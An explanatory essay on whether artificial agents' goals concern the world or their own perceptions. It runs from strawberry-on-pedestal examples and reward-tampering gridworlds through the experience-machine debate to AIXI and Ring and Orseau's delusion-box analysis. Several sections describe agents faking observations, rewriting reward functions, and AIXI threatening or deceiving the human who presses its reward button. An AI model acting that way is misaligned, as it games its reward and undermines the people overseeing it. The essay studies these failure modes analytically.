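# Should an artificial agent's goals concern the world or its own perceptions?

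## What can an agent's goal be about?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. The goal can concern the surroundings themselves, such as a clean floor or a cured patient. It can also concern the signals the agent receives, such as a camera image of a clean floor or a high score. Most of the time both kinds of goal lead to the same behaviour, because the easiest way to see a clean floor is to clean it. They can lead to different behaviour when the agent can change what it sees without changing what is there. Designers of AI systems therefore have to decide which kind of goal they want, and philosophers have long asked a similar question about people.

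### A strawberry on a pedestal

Suppose we tell a robot to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its camera. It could fetch a strawberry, or it could hold a picture of one in front of the lens. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses strawberries to distinguish two concepts that a machine might learn from the same training images, one of a certain arrangement of pixels and the other of the object in the room that causes those pixels. A machine with the pixel concept could complete its task with the picture, while a machine with the causal concept would still need a strawberry.

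The robot's goal can be about any step in the chain of causes that runs from the strawberry to the robot's reward. Light bounces off the strawberry and enters the camera, which turns it into an image. The robot combines the image with what it remembers and forms a belief about the pedestal. Then a rule inside the robot or a human supervisor evaluates the result, and the robot receives a reward, perhaps because the supervisor presses a button.

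| Link | What would satisfy a goal attached here | How to get it without a strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestal | A strawberry rests on it | No way |
| Light | The right pattern of light reaches the lens | A plastic strawberry, or a picture |
| Camera image | The image shows a strawberry | A picture, or a false image fed in behind the lens |
| Belief | The robot is confident that a strawberry is there | A change to the robot's memory |
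| Evaluation | The evaluator counts the task as done | A plastic strawberry that fools the supervisor, or a new rule |
| Reward | The reward arrives | A press on the button |

Some of these shortcuts come from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). In one example, a machine builds a small robot with legs, which runs to the supervisor's button and presses it. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar case, in which a human presses a button on seeing an apricot on a plate. As long as button presses coincide with apricots, an agent that learns to get the reward also learns to supply apricots. This fails once the agent can easily make fake apricots, take control of the button, alter the connection between the button and its own input, or take over the input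 channel itself.

### Definitions

An *observation*, or percept, is what the agent receives through its input channel at one moment, such as a single camera image for the robot. The *environment state* is how things are outside the agent, whether or not it observes them. The *history* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, and the *belief state* is the agent's internal summary of what the history implies about the environment. In the textbook account of *Agents Situated in Environments*, the agent updates its belief state with each new stimulus, then uses the updated state to decide what to do.

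A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can in expectation. The agent can apply this rule without receiving anything from outside. A *reward signal* is a number that the agent, or its training process, receives as a measure of success. Because this signal is an event in the world, an agent can set out to cause it.

For the strawberry task, three utility functions look like this:

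- u(state) = 1 if a strawberry is on the pedestal, and 0 otherwise.
- u(history) = 1 if the latest image in the history shows a strawberry on the pedestal, and 0 otherwise.
- u(belief) = the probability that the robot's belief state gives to there being a strawberry on the pedestal.

Suppose that fetching a strawberry works nine times in ten and that holding up the picture always produces the right image. Under u(state), fetching has an expected value of 0.9 and the picture has a value of 0. Under u(history), fetching still scores 0.9 but the picture scores 1, so the robot holds up the picture. Under u(belief), the result depends on memory. A robot that remembers holding up the picture will not believe afterwards that there is a strawberry, so the trick scores 0. If the robot can also erase that memory, it may later be almost certain that there is a strawberry, and the trick then scores higher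 than fetching.

A goal is *world-directed* if only a state of the environment can satisfy it, whatever the agent perceives. A goal is *perception-bound* if the agent's observations, rewards or experiences can satisfy it, whatever causes them. The robot's u(state) is world-directed, and the u(history) above is perception-bound.

Not every function of the history is so easily fooled, however. Take the robot's present model of the world and define

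u\*(history) = P(strawberry on the pedestal | history).

The history contains the robot's own actions, including raising the picture, so u\* gives that history a value near 0. Strictly speaking, u\* is still perception-bound, because if a stranger swapped the fruit for a perfect copy and left no trace in the history, u\* would keep its high value while u(state) would drop to 0. But a robot that maximises u\* makes the same choices as one that maximises u(state), because the expected value of u(state) is the average of u\* over the histories that might occur. The danger in a perception-bound goal therefore depends a good deal on which histories it scores highly.

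### Four kinds of goal

The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides the possibilities more finely. It draws a boundary between agent and environment ("Cartesian" recalls Descartes, who set the mind apart from the physical world). A utility function can then range over four things: observations, which cross the boundary into the agent; actions, which cross it into the environment; the environment's states; and the agent's internal states.

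An agent with a goal about *environment states* might collect stamps or, if human, be a utilitarian who gives no weight to their own welfare. An agent with a goal about *observations* might build itself a perfect virtual reality, or play a video game for the sight of the score. The post includes in this group people who would enter the experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience one likes. A machine that cares only about being happy has a goal about *internal states*, and one that just wants to twitch has a goal about *actions*. If the strawberry robot had a goal about actions, it might go through the motions of setting down a strawberry with nothing in its gripper. Mixed goals are common; many people, for example, care about both the world and their own happiness.

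The post's main example of a goal over environment states is a paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in writing about AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. This one can act on the world only through a computer. Its observations are the values that a 1080 by 1920 monitor can take, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. What appears on the screen is only sometimes correlated with the rest of the world, for instance through the news. Its utility function is nevertheless the number of paperclips in the universe, with no mention of the screen. A narrow channel of information does not by itself make a goal perception-bound. (How a goal comes to refer to paperclips, when all the agent ever gets is pixels, is a hard problem of its own.)

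The post *Locality of goals* credits an earlier version of the fourfold list to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. It replaces the categories with a measure of how far from the system one must look to check whether it has reached its goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Keep the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "no deaths from cancer anywhere" is far less local. The post borrows a point about thermostats from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A simple thermostat connected to different equipment would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so it seems wrong to credit it with a goal about heat. Adding a camera, a GPS receiver and some ability to reason would make it suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would become more plausible that its goal concerns this room.

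One commenter on the post doubted that the measure could work, because the distance depends on how the world happens to be, and someone could move the room to another continent. The same commenter also denied that environment goals exist. The commenter argued that an agent can only check its inputs, internal state and outputs, so "environment goal" would be shorthand for a goal over all three together. The equivalence between u\* and u(state) gives this view some support, at least for behaviour.

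But the objection confuses a goal being satisfied with the agent believing that it is. If the robot puts down a strawberry and the lights fail, its goal is met even though it cannot confirm this. If someone then swaps the strawberry for a plastic one in the dark, the robot may be sure when the lights come back that its goal is met, but it will be wrong. The commenter argued that nobody can be certain of having eaten an ice cream, because a clever magician or a virtual reality machine might be behind the experience. That is true, but it doesn't follow that people want certainty instead of ice cream.

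### What the agent evaluates, and whose verdict counts

Discussions of these goals often mix up two questions. One is whether the agent evaluates the world or its perceptions. The other is whether the evaluation that counts is the one given by the agent's current standard or the one its evaluator will give later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates these questions using two small grid worlds. (Reinforcement learning is the training of agents by reward.) In both worlds, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where its designers want only diamonds.

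In one of the worlds, the agent can change its reward function. Two tiles set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its value between +1 and −1. The function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An optimal standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it ends up receiving, instead sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

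In the other world, the standard is fixed, but the agent can tamper with its view. It sees only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to this view by visiting certain tiles. The fake diamonds move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. To get the most reward, the agent fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

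Whether an agent's goal concerns the world or its perceptions is a separate question from whether the agent judges success by its present standard or a future one. A strawberry robot might care about the actual pedestal but judge it by whatever rule is in its memory tomorrow. This robot would have no use for the picture, but it would have a reason to rewrite the rule so that an empty pedestal passes. A robot that judges tomorrow's camera images by today's rule would gain nothing by rewriting the rule, but the picture would still work. A robot that judges tomorrow's images by tomorrow's rule could use either trick. Only a robot that applies its present standard to the world itself has no reason to try either.

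### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means getting the signal or appearance of success by manipulating one's own reward, sensors or evaluator instead of doing what the signal was meant to track. It is called *self-delusion* when the agent falsifies its own observations. Holding up the picture is a crude example. The general case is the *delusion box*, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Usage varies, and Everitt and colleagues, for example, mention "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the reward function. The word also implies failure, which fits the view of a designer who wants a strawberry but not the case of a robot whose goal is the image.

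The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) features people with a wire into the pleasure centre of the brain, and his stories refer to real experiments on rats. James Olds and Peter Milner did the experiments at McGill University in Montreal and reported the result in Olds and Milner (1954).

Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds* that Olds meant to place electrodes in a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode landed in a different pathway. Olds gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to a certain corner of its box, and it kept coming back. Soon he could steer it almost anywhere with small shocks. After a day without food, the rat went into a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a shock available halfway down the right one. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, so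 it never reached the food.

In later experiments, rats delivered the current themselves by pressing a pedal. Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that they pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour when the current went to the most effective sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, enduring more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. Rats also learned a maze to get the current, so the pressing was not just a spasm. Their average time on the first run of the day, before any brain stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days.

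People retelling Olds's work, including Everitt and colleagues, tend to say the rats forgot food and sleep altogether, but his own results were more mixed. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed the pedal until they were exhausted, but rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have had enough after a while. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had free access for 24 hours. Olds also did the wiring himself, while the rats just found a pedal and learned what it did. Their behaviour is good evidence that a reward signal can take over an animal's conduct once the signal no longer depends on food or anything else of use, but much weaker evidence about an agent that understands its own wiring and has to decide whether to change it.

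### The main positions

On the world-directed view, an agent should pursue states of the environment. Taylor (2016) lists building systems that do this robustly as one of eight open research problems. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes a perception-bound view, drawing on Buddhist epistemology to define goals as classes of experience distributions that are equally good for the agent's purpose. Standard reinforcement learning is more plainly perception-bound, since the agent maximises the reward it receives.

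Several proposals lie between goals about the world and goals about perceptions. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes "observation-utility" agents, which apply their own utility function to the observations they predict instead of waiting for a reward. Bill Hibbard's proposal, which Everitt and colleagues take up, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the environment. Approval-directed agents choose each action for the approval a human would give it, and do not plan for the approval they could collect over time. Some people, like the commenter on *Locality of goals*, think goals about the world are only an elaborate kind of goal about inputs, memories and actions.

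## Do people want more than the right experiences?

Philosophers have mostly argued about perception-bound goals in people, as part of a debate about *well-being*, or what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. *Hedonists* about well-being think that only pleasure and pain count in themselves. They can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, but only because it leads to pleasure. If hedonists are right, a person who pursues only their own good has a perception-bound goal, and the world beyond their experience matters to that goal only as a cause of what they feel.

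### The experience machine

The best-known attack on hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), asks the reader to imagine a machine that can supply any experience. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were floating in a tank. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, you would think it was all happening. Nobody outside would need your help, because everyone else could plug in too. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in.

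He gave three reasons for refusing. First, we want to actually write the novel or make the friend, not just seem to. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank isn't brave, kind or anything else. Third, the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can make.

Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" could first make you as brave and kind as you liked, and a "result machine" could bring about in the world whatever results you would have produced. He thought we would still feel something was missing, and suggested that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality. This claim is stronger than the claim that people have goals about the world. Someone who only wanted a disease to disappear would be satisfied if a result machine eliminated it, but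 the people Nozick describes also want to take part in eliminating it.

Bramble (2016), in a survey article also titled *The Experience Machine*, puts the argument against hedonism in three lines:

1. Plugging in would not be best for you.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for you.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The argument works equally well against any theory on which only mental states count, whether or not pleasure is the only one that does.

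One argument for the first premise is that plugging in is not good for us because we don't want to do it. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, objects that this confuses two senses of "matters". Something can matter to us in that we care about it, or in that our lives go better for having it. He imagines that tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect everything else, and refuse a cure. They all care about smoking, but it would be odd to conclude that smoking makes their lives go well.

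Bramble agrees that the inference is bad but denies that Nozick made it. When Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks whether you would plug in only to help you see that plugging in would not be best for you. He has no further argument for the first premise and relies on readers finding it obvious. (Fred Feldman, a philosopher who defends a form of hedonism, reads the 1974 passage differently, as a claim about what people value and not about what is valuable.)

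If Bramble is right, some common objections are beside the point. You might refuse to enter the machine because it could break down or because you hate the thought of wires in your skull, but neither reason shows that life in a perfectly reliable machine would be good. Nozick's later book also has a case without a machine, in which a man is happy and proud but never finds out that the critics who praise his art are pretending, his wife has affairs, and his children detest him. However good that life felt, few people would want it for their own children.

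A hedonist can still try to explain the intuition away. Silverstein suggests that we come to want things other than happiness because pursuing them has made us happy in the past, so a strong desire for reality may be a product of conditioning. Bramble replies that this does not explain how my desire for something turns into a judgement that it is good for people in general. He also asks which intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of explanation. That seems to me the harder question for hedonists, because they could explain away the intuition that pleasure is good in a similar way.

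### What surveys found

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. Lorenzo Buscicchi reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* that about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons Nozick had ruled out, such as a worry that it might fail.

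Felipe De Brigard tested whether people would leave an experience machine, rather than enter one, in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the study, he asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine a man at the door who apologises for a mix-up, tells them their whole life so far has been a program in an experience machine, and asks if they would like to leave. De Brigard told one group nothing about life outside, a second that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

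Weijers also wrote a case meant to favour neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must choose to live permanently in the machine or outside it, and participants say which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

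| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown life (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

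De Brigard explains his results by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People want to stay where they think they already live, whether that is reality or a machine. Half of the third group turned down a fortune and a life in Monaco, which looks like attachment to the life they had. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard keeps this explanation and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

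Buscicchi cites only the 13 percent from this study and doesn't mention the prison. The first group is more informative. Status quo bias should have kept these students in the machine, and they had no reason to expect a more pleasant life outside, yet slightly more than half wanted to leave. Curiosity may explain some of these choices, but the obvious explanation is a wish for contact with reality. The groups were so small that one student changes the result by four percentage points. De Brigard also did not ask any of the students Nozick's own question, so the comparison with 84 percent is between two different samples.

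Staying might not be irrational either. *Experience machine experiments* (Weijers, 2018) discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people stay to keep their existing relationships, which could be a sensible reason. This suggestion is awkward for both sides, because if the friends are only part of the program, someone who stays for them isn't seeking contact with reality in Nozick's sense, but doesn't seem to be seeking only pleasure either.

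Rowland argues, about the first Boris case, that people can value both pleasure and reality but value pleasure more. Such people would send Boris into the machine for a much happier life, even though they aren't hedonists. De Brigard's figures fit this too, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When happiness was equal, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality. Buscicchi objects that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality in that case, because they give up no happiness by doing so, and that Rowland offered no "equally good" option. However, Rowland did ask participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That answers the objection about the missing option, but a choice that requires giving up no happiness is still weak evidence of how much people care about reality.

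These surveys suggest that many people want contact with reality and will give up some pleasure for it, though not an unlimited amount. Surveys can show roughly what people want, but they can't settle whether getting it is good for them. Buscicchi connects the two with an inference to the best explanation, that so many people care about reality because it is valuable. This inference is weaker when people's answers change with details that should make no difference. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it, and presents evidence that trained philosophers have such biases too. A hedonist can fairly say that Bramble's first premise is less secure than the textbooks suggest, but this doesn't support hedonism itself.

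### Getting what you want

The main rival to hedonism is *desire satisfactionism*, the theory that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If you want your daughter to be safe, her being safe satisfies the desire, whatever you feel and whether or not you hear about it. Some philosophers discuss a subjective version, on which it is enough to believe that you have what you want, but that is again a theory about mental states, and the machine is as much an objection to it as to hedonism. The standard version seems to imply the right answer about the machine, because most people want real friends and real achievements, and in the tank they would have neither, even though they would never notice.

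Derek Parfit raised a well-known difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger on a train who tells you about her ambitions, and you come to want very much for her to succeed. You never meet again, and you forget her. Years later she succeeds. Her success fulfills your desire, but it is hard to believe that it makes your life any better.

One remedy is to count only desires about your own life. Parfit tests this with the case of a parent in exile who will never learn what became of the children. If their lives go badly because the parent made mistakes in raising them, the parent has failed at part of their own life, so the restricted theory counts this as a misfortune for the parent. Some people agree, but others feel that things that never affect a person's experience cannot benefit or harm them, which is the intuition that makes hedonism attractive.

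A middle position holds that something is good for a person only if it is real and the person experiences it. Silverstein uses "satisfied" in a similar way in a footnote, where a desire is satisfied when the thing desired is the case and the person recognises that it is. On this view, the machine's friendships don't benefit you because they aren't real, and the stranger's success doesn't benefit you because you never hear of it. Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism is similar. It keeps pleasure as the only good but gives a pleasure more weight when the person takes it in something true, so it can reject Bramble's second premise. But the middle position implies that a scientist who dies the day before an experiment confirms her life's work gets nothing from the confirmation, and many of us would hesitate to say so.

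Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire satisfactionism. Desire satisfactionism implies that the machine may well be best for people who want to plug in, yet as Bramble observes, we tend to think that they are making a mistake. Lowe and Stenberg also ask whether someone who accepts the theory should want to *form* a desire to plug in. A person who came to want only certain experiences could have every desire satisfied in the machine, which is more than most of us can hope for outside it.

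*The Desire Machine* takes this further with a thought experiment in which minor surgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You still live in the real world, but you have nothing to regret and no motive to do anything. Your desires are satisfied, and you know it, so the middle position gives you no reason to refuse the surgery. The paper concludes that having it would plainly be bad for you. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, by contrast, advised people to want things to happen as they do, although he did not mean that they should stop acting.

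If we judge a change of desires by the old desires, almost any change is a mistake, and children who wanted to be astronauts should never have given up the idea. If we judge it by the new ones, it makes sense to acquire desires that are easy to satisfy, and the easiest are those the world already satisfies. A defender might require new desires to grow coherently out of old ones, but an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, and a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The requirement would also show only that one should not enter, and life after the surgery would still count as better.

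*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that desires can be more or less *fitting*, as fear is fitting when something is dangerous. Well-being is then the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. Wanting every injustice that occurs is not fitting, so satisfying that desire adds little. This gives the intended verdict, but it relies on a standard of what is worth wanting that does not come from the person's desires. One may then wonder how much the desires themselves contribute to well-being.

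### Is a virtual mountain a real one?

The discussion so far has assumed that life in the machine is unreal. In 1989 Nozick mentioned the question of whether the machine's experiences might make up a real world, but he set it aside. David Chalmers takes it up in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, with real effects on one another and on the people who use them. On this view a virtual tree is real even though it isn't made of wood. Chalmers also points out that Nozick's machine plays experiences chosen in advance, whereas people in an ordinary virtual world make choices as they go.

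In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines an experience machine in which everyone shares one virtual world, where they make choices, form friendships and achieve things. Climbing Kilimanjaro there takes the same planning and skill as climbing the mountain in Tanzania, and the achievement isn't made up. Crisp doubts that the difference between real and virtual matters to well-being. He thinks that if hedonism is wrong, it is because it leaves out goods such as friendship and understanding, and that this objection doesn't depend on the experience machine.

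A commenter on Crisp's post replied that the experience machine is really about truth. The commenter suggested that life in a virtual world could be good if people could find out that it was virtual and still tell true beliefs from false ones. This seems the better place to draw the line. A climber who knows that a mountain is virtual has really climbed it, but if she believes that she has been to Tanzania, she is wrong about something she may care about a great deal. World-directed goals can be about the contents of a computer, since a computer is part of the world. Nozick, however, thought that even a shared illusion, with everyone in the same tank, was objectionable.

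### When wanting changes the result

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that pleasure is worth wanting. In *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, Kusser and Spohn (1992) argue that even this claim creates a problem for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

The theory works backwards from outcomes to acts. Suppose you are considering a career as a teacher (A), which may or may not lead to your enjoying your work (B). Write I(A) for the value you give to teaching for its own sake, E(A) for the value it gets from its consequences, and T(A) for the total. Then

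E(A) = T(B) × P(B | A) + T(not-B) × P(not-B | A)

T(A) = I(A) + E(A)

If you value enjoyment at 10, and both its absence and teaching in itself at 0, then a 0.6 chance of enjoying teaching makes teaching worth 6 to you.

The calculation assumes that the chance of B depends on A, and not also on how much you value A. For events outside us this is nearly always true. Wanting a cake to rise, for example, affects the cake only through what you do in the kitchen. Once we know what you did, the wish makes no further difference to the probability that the cake rises, so Kusser and Spohn say that the act "screens off" the desire.

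Feelings are different, because a desire can affect them within the person, without any act. Two men watch the Broncos score the first touchdown of a Super Bowl, and one exults while the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman is miserable when she becomes pregnant, and two years later she is pregnant again and very happy, because now she wants a baby. The probability in the formula should therefore be P(B | A and T(A) = x), the chance that you will enjoy teaching if you do it and value it at x, but x is what the formula was supposed to calculate.

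It does not help to guess at your own valuation and average over the guesses. The average would yield a definite value for T(A), and you would no longer be uncertain about it. All one can ask is that the value be consistent with itself:

x = I(A) + T(B) × P(B | A and T(A) = x) + T(not-B) × P(not-B | A and T(A) = x)

Suppose that people who value teaching at 5 or more have a 0.8 chance of enjoying it, and everyone else has a chance of 0.2. With the other numbers as before, x = 8 solves the equation, and so does x = 2. If another career is worth a safe 5, you should become a teacher on the first solution and not on the second, and the theory gives no way to derive which one is yours. Now reverse the chances, for people who pursue a thing so grimly that they cannot enjoy it. A value below 5 leads to 8, a value of 5 or more leads to 2, and there is no solution at all. (Kusser and Spohn note that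 suitable continuity assumptions may rule this case out.)

The point has been traced to Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who argued against hedonism in sermons published in the 1720s. Butler held that self-love needs particular appetites, because happiness consists in getting the objects of those appetites. The problem also arises for non-hedonists who value some of their own inner states for their own sake. Defining utility as expected satisfaction doesn't solve it. Your expectation of enjoying something can affect whether you enjoy it, so you would need to know your expectation before you could form it.

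Kusser and Spohn doubt that anyone could pick the solution with the highest value and come to want things that much. Few of us know how satisfying free climbing would be if we wanted to be free climbers, and we can't adopt a desire at will. They see the equation more as a description of learning. When the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades, a person's desires no longer match the satisfaction they bring, and something has to change, but the equation doesn't specify what.

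The circle arises only for some feelings. If you try an exotic dish and your liking for the taste doesn't depend on how much you wanted it, the ordinary calculation works. The circle can also arise for outside events, since a host who sees from your face that you long to leave may end the party early. But a customer choosing from Nozick's library would run into it constantly. How much you would enjoy seeming to write a great novel, for example, depends on how much you want to be a novelist. The machine could adjust your desires to suit the program, but then you would have to choose the desires too, and you may not be able to judge what the new ones would be worth from the ones you have now.

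## Why might an agent with goals about its perceptions deceive itself?

People who turn down Nozick's machine usually care about something outside it, but an artificial agent might not. Its designers could give it a single goal that depends only on what it perceives, and the intelligence to pursue that goal by any route it can find. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what several such agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They modelled the agents on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. Such an agent doesn't misunderstand its situation, so if it falsifies its observations, the reason must be its goal.

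### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) built AIXI by combining two older theories, decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Decision theory covers how to act when you know how likely each outcome is, and Solomonoff's theory covers how to predict a sequence when you don't know what is producing it.

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. It treats every computer program that could be producing its inputs as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program counts 32 times as much as a 15-bit one. When an observation contradicts a program, AIXI discards the program. To choose an action, it picks the one with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. It calculates this by alternating between averaging over the observations it might receive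 and picking its best reply, much as a chess program alternates between the two players' moves.

As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is ideal only in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. Another agent may do better in a given world. Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm computes its choices. Hutter himself described it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

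AIXI is a reinforcement learner, so its goal concerns only its perceptions. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, pictures AIXI as trying to raise some bars on a screen without connecting them to any pattern in the world. This is a little unfair, because AIXI's hypotheses can include what causes the bars, although it has no preference about anything except the bars. If someone gives the rewards by pressing a button, a clever enough AIXI could threaten or deceive that person, or have them replaced. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that Hutter discussed the possibility of such threats in 2005.

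In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) made this a general objection to reward maximisers. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever its designers intended. People have other goals, so Dewey argued that very intelligent reinforcement learners will often work against us, and proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) seem to accept much of this objection. They write that AIXI would arguably seek power even if doing so harmed its creators, whatever form the rewards took, and they extend the model to other utility functions over histories.

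Dewey's complaint applies even if the agent isn't wrong about anything. An AIXI that has threatened Bob may accurately see that he is frightened and pressing a button. To deceive itself, it would also need a way to change what it sees.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau give their agents this ability by splitting the world outside the agent in two. An inner environment produces an observation, oᵉ. A delusion box, d, then turns it into the observation o that the agent receives:

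o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it. Every action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. For the strawberry robot, the program would determine what the camera image shows and the ordinary action would move the arm. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so it does not react to the deception.

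The agents all choose actions as AIXI does, but each has its own utility function u. If h is the history so far and a is a possible action, then

value(h, a) = the sum over observations o of P(o | h, a) × value(h, a, o)

value(h) = w × u(h) + the highest value(h, a) over all actions a

Here w is the weight the agent gives to that step of the future. Only u and w differ between the agents.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Which future steps count |
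|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, with the value halving at each step |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

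### Three agents that use the box

The reinforcement learner has an easy shortcut. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest of the observation alone. Whether it does so depends on P(DB), the probability it gives to there being a delusion box at all. Let r be the average reward it would earn without using the box. If it uses the box, its expected reward per step is at least

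P(DB) × 1

even if it gets nothing in worlds that have no box. If it doesn't use the box, its expected reward is at most

P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

which assumes perfect rewards in worlds that have no box. The first amount is larger when P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is about 67 percent sure the box exists. With an average reward of 0.8, it needs to be about 83 percent sure, because it has less to gain.

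An agent that earns generous rewards may still deceive itself. Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will use the box *no later* than this point, and both of their assumptions make using the box less attractive. Suppose instead that the agent looks 100 steps ahead, earns 0.8 per step by ordinary work in any world, and can spend one step trying to use a box, then go back to work if nothing happens. Ordinary work is worth 80. Trying the box is worth 100 if there is one and 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the box exists is above about 4 percent.

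Aslanides (2017) demonstrates this behaviour in *AIXIjs*, where a simplified version of AIXI searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the second tile is within six steps, then heads straight there. After that, every action is equally rewarding, and the agent has no reason to do anything useful. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate the point, and the agent evidently had a model of what the tile would do before reaching it. The demonstration therefore confirms the logic of the argument but isn't evidence about how often agents discover such shortcuts for themselves.

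The goal-seeker is in a hurry, because a goal it reaches in n steps is worth only 2^−n. Suppose it could reach its goal with ten real actions, or satisfy the same test with three fake observations. The real route is worth at most 2^−10, or 1/1024. The fake route is worth at least P(DB) × 2^−3, or P(DB)/8. The agent prefers the fake when

P(DB) > 2^(3 − 10) = 1/128

so a probability of less than 1 percent is enough. In general the threshold is 2 to the power of the number of fake observations minus the number of real actions.

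This low figure comes mostly from the agent's impatience. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1 percent instead of half, saving seven steps would matter much less, and the threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 93 percent. A patient goal-seeker might still use the box if the real route were likely to fail, since the box can always fake the observations that meet its goal.

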